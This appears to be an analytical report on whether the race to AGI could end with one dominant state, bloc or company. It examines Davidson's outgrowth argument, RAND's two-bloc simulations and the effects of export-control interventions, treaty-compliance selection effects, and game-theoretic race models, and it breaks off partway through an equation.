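# Measuring how laws, norms and allied counter-threats affect whether the race to advanced AI ends in one dominant actor

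## What has to be measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do every task a person can do. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build it, and both governments treat the contest as a matter of national security. The United States, for instance, restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In most technological races, the losers eventually copy the winner. Some analysts expect this race to end differently, because AGI could do the research that leads to better AI, and a small lead might then grow until nobody else could catch up.

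*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the most abrupt way one actor could become dominant. In this scenario, the first project to build AGI decides whom the system obeys. The AGI then quickly improves itself far beyond human ability, and the project uses it to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from building their own AGI. Forethought calls this speculative. Its likelihood depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it stays that fast, and whether the project can manage without outside suppliers.

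Laws, norms or threats from other states might stop such a leader. Estimating the probability of that first requires a definition of the outcome.

### Three thresholds for dominance

In this report, a state, bloc or company is dominant once the others together can no longer check it. Analysts draw the line in different places. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". His definition doesn't depend on the actor's economic size or on whether it uses the advantage to seek domination.

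In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson measures output and asks when growth alone could put a country or trading bloc far ahead of everyone else. It would have to start with more than 50 percent of world output and would end with more than 99 percent.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, takes a third approach. It models two blocs, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage once economic feedback keeps widening its lead and no feasible policy of the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. Because this definition concerns the direction in which the gap is moving, even a modest gap can qualify. Sytsma sorts his simulation runs using a severity threshold, a 100-fold gap in income between the blocs, but warns that this threshold is not the definition.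 He also separates the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so.

In the invented cases below, "income" means total output.

| Case | Decisive strategic advantage | Shares of world output | 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader has 30% of world output and can disarm every other military at a stroke | Yes | No | No |
| Leader has 60%; the rest form one bloc and keep their nuclear weapons | No | Starting condition only | No (1.5-fold) |
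| Leader has 60%, its rival 0.5%, third countries 39.5% | Depends on the third countries' arms | Starting condition only | Yes (120-fold) |
| Leader has 99.5%; the one remaining rival has nuclear forces that would survive an attack | Doubtful | End state | Yes (199-fold) |

The two economic measures disagree in the third case because a share of world output covers every country, while RAND's gap compares the leader with one follower. A leader can far outproduce its rival while third countries still produce two-fifths of world output. The fourth case matters more for studying threats, because a country with half a percent of world output can still own warheads. Output data alone may therefore make a leader look dominant even when other countries can restrain it.

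### How a leader could outgrow the world

Davidson's argument needs a closer look, because the leader in it need not attack anyone or break any international norm. Economies have lately grown at a roughly exponential rate, doubling about every 30 years, and if two countries grow at the same exponential rate the ratio between them never changes. With AGI, a country could spend output on more AI and robot workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic curve:

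Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant, the same for every country. On this curve an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the bigger economy always grows faster. If two closed economies start with 60 and 40 percent of world output, the leader's output under the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Nine-tenths of the way to that date, the leader has 86 percent of world output, and 99.5 percent of the way there, it has 99 percent. Real economies do not reach infinity, and Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

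The 50 percent condition comes from how trade affects growth. Countries that trade extensively grow as one unit, so if the United States, with about a quarter of world output, stopped trading with the rest of the world, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the US share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would bring the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Ending trade would hurt, since no country makes everything it needs, but if every economy temporarily lost two-thirds of its output, the leader's share would not change.

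Davidson has more trouble with diffusion, because the leader has to discover each technology and everyone else can copy it. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 made similar systems much easier to reproduce, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. AGI might strengthen this effect. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems' advice to foreign manufacturers. If those manufacturers were German, for example, the new robots would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He can imagine a US-led bloc doing this to authoritarian countries by extending today's chip controls, or a small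 group doing it after a coup, but he does not know whether anyone would.

A leader that got far ahead might make its lead permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A single company would have a harder time. If it acquired $1 trillion of factories and robots, and these doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Davidson calls this plausible but unlikely, in part because the company would have to hold off its own government the whole time.

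He deliberately excludes military intervention, so his conclusion applies only to a world in which nobody uses force against the leader, and it does not estimate the overall chance of dominance. The claim that the leader breaks no norm also needs a qualification, which he more or less supplies. Blocking diffusion would mean banning profitable sales and shutting fellow democracies out of trade, which many Americans would object to, so domestic norms could restrain a leader even where no international norm applies.

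### Laws, norms and allied counter-threats

A law restrains an actor through penalties that some authority can enforce. A court can fine a company and a government can take it over, which is why Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely type of AGI project to end up ruling the world. A norm restrains an actor because it has come to think the conduct is wrong, or because it cares what others will think of it. An allied counter-threat is a threat by other states to harm the actor unless it holds back. Forethought's examples are threats to go to war or to withhold components that chip factories need. The threatening states might demand a copy of the leader's model in return for backing down.

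The leader's own allies have a reason to join in counter-threats against it. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 band together and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. Allies who expect this may prefer that no bloc forms, although a shared ideology could reassure them.

*The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law* (Zaelke and Higdon, 2006) divides theories of compliance into two groups. Under a logic of consequences, actors weigh what they would lose by breaking a rule. Under a logic of appropriateness, they do what they think is right for someone in their position. Laws and counter-threats work through the first logic, and sincere convictions work through the second. Reputation is harder to classify, because an actor may protect its good name only for the later benefits. The paper finds that compliance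 improves more when policy combines the two logics. Combining them is therefore sensible for governments, but it makes the effect of each force harder to measure separately.

The World Trade Organization shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of a legal ruling from the effect of the retaliation behind it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes the procedure as its members designed it. A panel ruled on whether a state had broken trade rules. Unless every member objected, the ruling stood and the injured state received permission to retaliate. The procedure therefore combined a legal judgment, a public mark against the offender's name, and harm from other states' tariffs. Under the older trade agreement, either party could veto both the ruling and the retaliation, and members authorised sanctions only once. We can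 learn something about the whole package by comparing the two periods, but we can't isolate the effect of the threat, because the reform strengthened the ruling and the retaliation together while members were also taking on more demanding commitments. Isolating it would require a case with the same ruling and no retaliation behind it.

### A simple accounting scheme

It helps to split the chance of dominance into steps. The scheme here is an illustration, and other ways of cutting it up would do as well:

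P(dominance) = P(a large lead arises) × P(it lasts) × P(the leader uses it) × P(nobody stops the leader)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. If the four factors were 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, numbers chosen only for easy arithmetic, their product would be 0.06, or 6 percent. A credible threat from other states that lowered the last factor to 0.4 would reduce the product to 4 percent. If the first factor were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same threat would reduce the product from 1.2 to 0.8 percent. The effect of a threat therefore depends heavily on factors that the threat does not change.

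The conditions are easy to get wrong, especially in the last factor. If threats have already deterred the cautious leaders, those who go ahead anyway will tend to be reckless or well defended, and others will stop them less often. Using the success rate of threats against all leaders as the last factor would count the deterred leaders twice.

One policy can also push two factors in opposite directions. Export controls may keep a rival from getting a large lead, but according to Davidson they are also the most likely way for a US-led bloc to make its own lead last. Forethought expects that countries that fear a coming world government may steal the leader's model, cut corners on safety or attack.

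Bostrom and Sytsma define their thresholds by what the leader is able to do, so whether it chooses to use its lead doesn't affect whether the threshold is met, and the third factor equals one. Davidson leaves out military force and so assumes away much of the fourth factor.

### Counterfactuals and selection effects

The effect of a law, norm or threat is the probability of the outcome without it minus the probability with it, which is called the risk difference. In the example above, this is 6% minus 4%, or 2 percentage points. We can only observe what happens either with the measure or without it, so we have to estimate the counterfactual, which is what would have happened otherwise.

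States mostly keep the treaties they sign, but this tells us little about whether treaties change their behaviour, because states choose which treaties to sign and prefer ones they can keep. This selection effect can lead us to credit a treaty with behaviour its members would have shown anyway. Downs and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a school board member who cuts the orchestra's rehearsals, attends some concerts, and hears no more wrong notes than in a district that kept its rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

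Downs and colleagues judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need harsher enforcement. In their model of two states with 100 percent tariffs, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even endless retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent. A treaty that required the leader in an AI race to give up its lead would be very deep, so the good compliance record of shallow treaties is poor evidence of whether states would comply with it.

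von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to put a size on the selection effect. Her case is Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, whose signatories promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions such as trade. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 country-years, or 26 percent, and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76 percent. Taken at face value, the treaty is worth 50 points. But countries started dropping their restrictions about four years before they signed, and the Fund usually urged them to sign only after they had done so. Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the drug.

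An earlier study by Beth Simmons controlled for observable differences and estimated the effect at up to 27 points. Von Stein also corrected for unobserved differences, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. She found an effect of 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost none after that. She estimated that selection accounts for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect found with the standard method.

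Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed nearly all of this. A treaty can screen out unwilling states and still constrain the ones that sign. Some of the good behaviour before signing may also be an effect of the treaty, if governments were preparing to keep their promise. They also reran von Stein's model without its correction for selection, and the first-year estimate rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points, so most of the drop from 27 must come from her other modelling choices. When they matched signatories with similar non-signatories, their estimate for the year after signing was 24.2 points (95 percent interval 3.9 to 43.1).

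That reply seriously weakens von Stein's estimates but does less to answer her concern, because matching can only balance what somebody has measured, and an interval that wide leaves room for a small effect. Competent researchers had 3,100 country-years of data on one treaty, more observations than anyone has of a race to AGI, and their estimates still ranged from almost nothing to 27 points.

### Scoring a regime

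A risk difference does not show how much better a regime could have done. (A regime, in this literature, is a set of international rules and the institutions around them.) In 2000 Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, proposed a score that does:

E = (actual − no-regime) / (optimum − no-regime)

A score of zero means that the regime changed nothing, and a score of one means that it achieved everything a perfect regime could have. The study applied this score to two European treaties on air pollution and found that they had positive effects but fell far short of the optimum. It estimated the no-regime value by interviewing long-standing experts and averaging their answers. The study suggests that the same idea could work for international security.

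Suppose the chance of a dominant actor is 10 percent with no regime, 6 percent under the actual regime and 2 percent under the best possible one. The score is (6 − 10) / (2 − 10), or 0.5. If the true no-regime figure were 7 percent, the score would be 0.2, so an error of three points in a number nobody can observe cuts the score by more than half. The score also doesn't show how much the regime lowers the chance. A regime that lowers it from 10 to 9.5 percent, where 9 was the best possible, also gets 0.5, although the reduction is only an eighth as large. Helm and Sprinz recognise that scores become unstable when the possible improvement is small, and they report a sensitivity figure with each score. The risk difference ought to be reported with it too.

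Oran Young, a leading scholar of regimes, objected to both reference points. Helm and Sprinz treat the no-regime outcome as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no state gains by changing its policy alone, but many games have several such equilibria. In *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal concede the point, though they reply that any theory in political science leaves things out. Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, welcomed scores that allow comparison but still judged both problems unsolved. He had also complained that the score ignores side effects, so a regime that does more harm than good could score well. This is a serious problem for counter-threats, because a threat of war that lowers the chance of dominance from 10 to 6 percent scores 0.5 even if it raises the chance of nuclear war by five percentage points.

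## A simulated race between two economic blocs

Sytsma used his two-bloc model to simulate 4,000 races and picked out those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. He then reran those races with the follower intervening partway through. Each race can therefore be compared with and without the intervention, which is impossible with historical cases. But the results depend heavily on a few assumptions, especially how often a lead in AI helps the leader pull further ahead.

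### Four gaps and three equations

The model tracks four gaps. The technology gap (x) compares how much a unit of labour produces in each bloc, whether a person or an AI does the work. The deployment gap (z) compares how much AI labour the two economies use. The hardware gap (h) compares the chips, data centres and electricity available to run it, and the capital gap (κ) compares factories and other assets per person. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity, 1.61 means a fivefold lead and 4.61 a hundredfold lead. When hardware is plentiful, the gap in income per person (y) is:

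Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

Three equations describe how the gaps change. A dot marks a rate of change per year.

Δẋ = φ + λxΔx + β min(Δz, Δh)

Δż = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δḣ = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts a fixed number of months and then fades. After that, the technology gap changes as the leader learns from the AI systems it has in use (β), counting only those it has the hardware to run. The gap also grows or shrinks in proportion to its size, at a rate set by λx. If λx is −0.15, diffusion alone shrinks the gap by about 15 percent a year. If λx is positive, the lead reinforces itself, because the leader's better AI helps it build still better AI.

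Better technology makes AI worth using more widely (ρ), while the follower's adoption narrows the deployment gap (λz). The τ term acts as a brake only when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows. In the last equation, a richer bloc can buy more hardware (μ), and the follower's building programme narrows the hardware gap (λh).

The simulation models capital movement in two ways. In the fast version, capital moves immediately to wherever it is most productive, and the income gap becomes Δx + Δz. In the slow version, the capital gap adjusts towards the income gap at 7 to 12 percent a year. When hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz in the income formulas, because idle AI produces nothing.

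### When a lead grows by itself

Once the head start has faded, the gaps either shrink towards zero or feed one another. If hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, they grow when

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of a loop in which AI in use improves the technology and better technology puts more AI into use. The right side multiplies the two rates at which the follower catches up. If hardware is scarce, the loop runs through investment instead, and the gaps grow when

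βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma points out that neither condition requires a positive λx, so a leader can pull away even while its technology is leaking to the follower.

The two conditions give different results for his "stable gap" example, in which all three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is 1. The deployment gap settles at 2.67, where the push from technology (0.4) equals the follower's catch-up (0.15 × 2.67). Learning then adds 0.2 × 2.67, or 0.53, to the technology gap each year, while diffusion removes only 0.15, so the gap grows, as the formula predicts (0.08 > 0.0225).

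If hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, the same technology gap supports a hardware gap of only 0.5. Learning then adds 0.1 a year while diffusion still removes 0.15, so the technology gap shrinks (0.01 < 0.015). With these numbers, hardware does become scarce early on, because desired deployment rises faster than the leader can build. Keeping the leader short of hardware would therefore protect the follower, and relieving the shortage could turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

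Sytsma sets out four such examples, which he does not offer as forecasts. The table applies both conditions to each.

| Example | λx | λz and λh | β | ρ | μ | Hardware plentiful | Hardware scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Shrinks (0.005 < 0.0625) | Shrinks (0.0005 < 0.06) |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Grows (0.08 > 0.0225) | Shrinks (0.01 < 0.015) |
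| Development flywheel | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Grows (0.81 > 0.04) | Grows (0.09 > 0.02) |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Grows (0.01 > −0.01) | Grows (0.015 > 0.005) |

The conditions show whether the lead grows or shrinks, but not how fast. In the stable gap example with scarce hardware, the slowest-fading part of the lead takes about 32 years to halve. If β and μ are each raised by a fifth, the lead grows (0.0144 > 0.0135), but by less than half a percent a year. An observer with 20 years of data could hardly tell the two cases apart, although only the growing lead would count as a decisive economic advantage.

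### The 4,000 races

For each race, Sytsma drew each parameter independently at random, with every value in its range equally likely. He acknowledges that only some of the ranges are based on evidence.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| λx, effect of the technology gap on itself | −0.30 to 0.50 | Low end: how fast research knowledge goes out of date. High end: a calculation about automated AI research |
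| λz, catch-up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| λh, catch-up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| μ, income reinvested in hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 | Extra AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP |
| β and ρ, the learning and adoption effects | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ, the hardware brake | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
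| φ, ξ and ψ, the head start | 0 to 1 | No precedent |

He combined four lengths of head start with fast and slow capital, which makes eight groups of 500 races.

| Head start | Capital | Gap converges | Gap diverges but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
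| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The length of the head start has almost no effect on whether the gap converges. That depends on the feedback parameters, which have the same ranges in every group. However, more races reach a 100-fold gap in time when the head start is longer. Slow capital delays the growth of the gap but does not close it.

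Some of the head starts are very large. With φ and ξ at their average value of 0.5, a two-year head start adds 1 to the technology gap and 1 to the deployment gap. If capital is fast and hardware keeps up, the leader is then more than seven times as rich as the follower before any feedback begins. But "divergence" in this model is often modest. The races that diverge without reaching a 100-fold gap make up 28 percent of the total, and after 20 years their leaders are on average only about 30 percent richer than their followers.

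Of the 2,024 races that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. In 80 of the other 82, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in scarce hardware. The leader pulled away through learning and deployment alone in only two races, because a leader that deploys AI quickly soon runs short of hardware.

### Intervening at a fivefold gap

Sytsma reran the 2,024 races from the moment the leader became five times as rich as the follower, with the follower applying one of two policy packages from then on. "Full-stack denial" represents tight controls on the leader's advanced chips and restrictions on its supply chains and construction. "Ecosystem containment" represents technical standards, certification and procurement rules that keep the leader's AI out of allied and third-country markets. In both cases the weaker bloc acts against the stronger one, unlike US chip controls, which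 are used to hold back a rival that is behind.

Each package changes the model's parameters. Medium denial lowers β and μ by 20 percent, raises τ by 40 percent, and subtracts 0.04 from λx and 0.02 from λh. Medium containment lowers β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent and subtracts 0.02 from λz. The weak versions make changes half as large, and the strong versions make changes one and a half times as large. The delays in the table are averages for only the races that still reached the 100-fold gap.

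| Intervention | Self-reinforcing lead: 100-fold gap avoided | Delay | No self-reinforcing lead: 100-fold gap avoided | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 0.0 years | 9.6% | 0.4 years |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 0.0 years | 14.5% | 0.8 years |
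| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Denial does better than containment because it weakens several links in the loop, including the technology gap's effect on itself. Containment changes only what happens after the leader has better technology. The percentages for races without a self-reinforcing lead come from only about 80 races, so chance could move the 67.5 percent figure by ten points either way.

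Acting early matters because feedback compounds. In a simplified version of the model, income depends only on a self-reinforcing technology gap, and subtracting 0.04 from λx multiplies the final log gap by e^(−0.04T), where T is the number of years left. A leader on course for a 1,000-fold gap then ends with a 44-fold gap if the follower acts 15 years before the end, and a 286-fold gap if it acts five years before. In the full model, strong denial prevents the 100-fold gap in about 25 percent of races with a self-reinforcing lead when the follower acts early, and in 11.5 percent when it waits for a fivefold gap.

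Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this for self-reinforcing leads but much less for other leads. Without a self-reinforcing lead, strong denial works about equally well over a range of early starting points, and at the fivefold gap it succeeds three times as often as weak denial. A follower in this kind of race could wait a while without losing much if it could act forcefully later, but it might not know which kind of race it was in.

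### How far the assumptions decide the result

Sytsma draws λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5 percent of races begin with a self-reinforcing lead. Within the ranges he sampled, a positive λx makes the gap diverge whatever the other parameters are. These races therefore diverge by assumption, and the high share reaching a 100-fold gap mostly reflects the range chosen for λx. He presents the simulations as a map of possible outcomes and warns against reading them as forecasts, but readers could easily mistake "about half of races end in a 100-fold gap" for a real-world probability.

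We can adjust for the choice. Of the roughly 2,500 races with a positive λx, 78 percent reached the 100-fold gap, and of the roughly 1,500 others, 5.5 percent did. If p is the probability of a self-reinforcing lead, then

P(100-fold gap) ≈ 0.78p + 0.055(1 − p)

The next table combines this formula with the results for medium denial. It assumes that the follower always intervenes at the fivefold gap.

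| Probability of a self-reinforcing lead | 100-fold gap without denial | With medium denial | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (the RAND simulations) | 50.6% | 46.2% | 4.4 points |
| 25% | 23.5% | 19.5% | 4.0 points |
| 10% | 12.7% | 8.9% | 3.8 points |
| 0% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 3.7 points |

The chance of a 100-fold gap falls by 90% from the top row to the bottom, but the risk difference barely changes. Denial removes a small share of the risk when the lead is self-reinforcing and a large share when it isn't, and with these particular numbers the larger share happens to roughly offset the lower risk.

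The size of each intervention is also an assumption, and it largely explains why denial looks so weak against self-reinforcing leads. Positive values of λx run from 0 to 0.50, so subtracting 0.04 makes λx negative in only the lowest 8 percent of that range. For the weak and strong versions of denial, the figures are 4 and 12 percent. Denial worked in 3.0 percent of races in the weak version, 6.2 percent with the 0.04 subtraction and 11.5 percent in the strong version. The match is partly luck, because races with a λx near zero are less likely to reach 100-fold and denial changes other parameters too. But if Sytsma had subtracted 0.25, λx would have turned negative across half of its positive range. Sytsma did not base the choice of 0.04 on evidence about real export controls or sanctions.

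The upper limit of 0.50 has problems of its own. AI software now becomes about twice as efficient every six months, a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research would quadruple the pace, that half of the progress matters for technology in general, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after diffusion:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.5 and uses it as λx, which multiplies the gap in the equation. This is a mistake, because the figure is an extra speed. A constant extra speed makes the log gap grow in a straight line, whereas a λx of 0.5 makes it grow by 65 percent a year. Over 20 years, that would turn a 1 percent technology lead into a ratio of about 10 to the power of 95. A constant extra speed of 0.53 would still produce a 100-fold technology gap in about nine years, so the danger would remain after correcting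 the mistake, but the outcome would depend much more on how long the leader stayed faster. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap widened, the runaway growth would end at a very large but finite gap.

### Evidence on whether AI progress feeds itself

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the feedback that λx depends on. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power. They measured progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI benchmarks. By their rough calculation, this would happen if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reported gains among AI engineers suggest about 9 percent per point since the launch of coding agents. The feedback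 is therefore too weak now, but it has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

Their question concerns acceleration, which is not quite the same as a widening gap between two blocs. The two can be connected if we suppose that the blocs have equal computing power and follow the same law of progress. Let E be the percentage by which discovery speeds up when AI software becomes 1 percent more efficient, g the yearly growth of efficiency and d the yearly rate of diffusion. Near parity,

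λx ≈ (E − 1)g − d

The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is E = 1. If E is below one, as the 9 percent figure implies, λx is negative even without diffusion. If E is above one, the sign of λx depends on how fast diffusion closes the gap. For example, if efficiency triples every year (g = 1.1) and diffusion removes 15 percent of the gap a year, the lead is self-reinforcing only if E is above about 1.14.

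Diffusion could be much faster than that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and closes 10.6 percent of the remaining gap every month by picking up the leader's methods. That is an annual rate of about 1.28, four times the fastest that Sytsma allows, and it would require E to exceed 2.1. The comparison is loose, because Gan measures the gap on a capability scale instead of in logarithms and chose his rate to fit a scenario. Still, the recent record suggests that leads can erode quickly. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent by February 2025.

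It is also doubtful that a single λx would hold for 20 years. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will speed up some parts of AI research more than others. If training a model takes two processes and AI makes one of them nearly effortless, the other still takes as much work as before, and progress slows again. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code, from the broad abilities that raise output across an economy. AI might get rapidly better at improving AI while the rest of the economy gained much less. In the RAND model one variable, x, covers both, so any acceleration in AI research directly raises national income.

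For these reasons, 62.5 percent looks too high as a probability that today's leader has a self-reinforcing lead. The probability in five years is much harder to estimate, because the feedback is strengthening and nobody outside the AI companies can measure it well.

### Where laws, threats and allies would enter

Sytsma says that his model leaves out institutional responses, the formation of alliances and the non-economic side of the competition. Leaving out alliances affects how we should read the intervention results. At the fivefold gap, a follower with a fifth of the leader's income per person is supposed to restrict the leader's supply of advanced chips. It could do so only if it controlled something the leader could not make or buy elsewhere, or had help from countries that did, and a two-bloc model has no other countries.

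The RAND simulations also leave out theft and force. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current cybersecurity cannot stop states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and that states that feared subjugation would consider sabotage and military attack. A single theft would shrink the technology gap at once but leave λx unchanged. With a λx of 0.3, a gap cut to a tenth of its size would grow back in about eight years. Repeated thefts would act as faster diffusion and could make λx negative, which no intervention in the simulations does reliably.

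The two blocs also cannot make a deal. Gan does model one, in which both countries stop advancing their AI and pay to monitor each other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated would need less and less time to make the same progress. The follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. In his example, both sides benefit from keeping the agreement until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out any agreement. These dates depend on assumed national payoffs, but they show how a model of the race could include the cost of monitoring and its effect on how long an agreement lasts.

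Some countervailing forces would fit into the RAND equations as they stand. A law that made the leader license its technology would lower λx, and a coalition of chip suppliers could lower μ and λh. A counter-threat would not fit, because it is meant to work before anyone carries it out, and the simulated leader makes no choices and so cannot back down. Including deterrence would require the probability that a threatened leader gives up the race or accepts limits, which cannot be estimated from the 4,000 simulated races. If that probability were 20 percent in every race, the threat would prevent a fifth of the 100-fold gaps, more than twice as many as medium denial does in the simulations.

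## Parameters that govern the decision to race

Game theorists have built several models of the AI race in which, unlike in Sytsma's simulations, the competitors decide how much risk to take. This work goes back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is one minus its safety level. If no team knows anyone's skill, the risk of disaster is

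1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least en. Here n is the number of teams, μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and e is enmity, which equals one when a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk and five teams run an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk completely. If everyone knows who is ahead, the risk for two hostile teams rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a close rival cuts more corners.

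### When holding back is an equilibrium

The teams in that model choose how safely to race. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) instead ask when two countries would both keep to a slower pace. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Whoever builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. At equal pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

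When the rival holds back, accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the temptation to race, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the extra value of coming first instead of second. If A is 120, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the temptation is 0.2 × 100, or 20. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and expect 60 each, although they would have expected 70 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

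If c is 25, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will incur c either way and would only lower its own chance of winning by holding back. The payoffs imply that a country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is holding back is above the temptation divided by c. This threshold is 80 percent when c is 25 and 20 percent when c is 100.

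Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this logic to argue that verification need not be perfect. They think a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability, would be so dangerous that states would race only if they expected others to. In their example, both states get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. Each should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do so. But this threshold is low because of the large gap between 10 and 1, which they chose for illustration. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese control as bad as extinction, it builds ASI.

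AGI may take many rounds of investment, and this changes the calculation. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. A country earns H per round from ordinary AI products when both hold back, F when it accelerates alone and D when both accelerate. If each country must pick one pace and keep it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < H − F

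With a temptation of 20, a c of 10 and a p of 0.9, an actor has to earn at least 1.1 more per round by holding back than by accelerating alone. That seems unlikely, since faster development should usually bring better products sooner.

Retaliation helps more. Abraham and colleagues also consider a pact in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. The condition for keeping it simplifies to

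c + (p/(1 − p))(H − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

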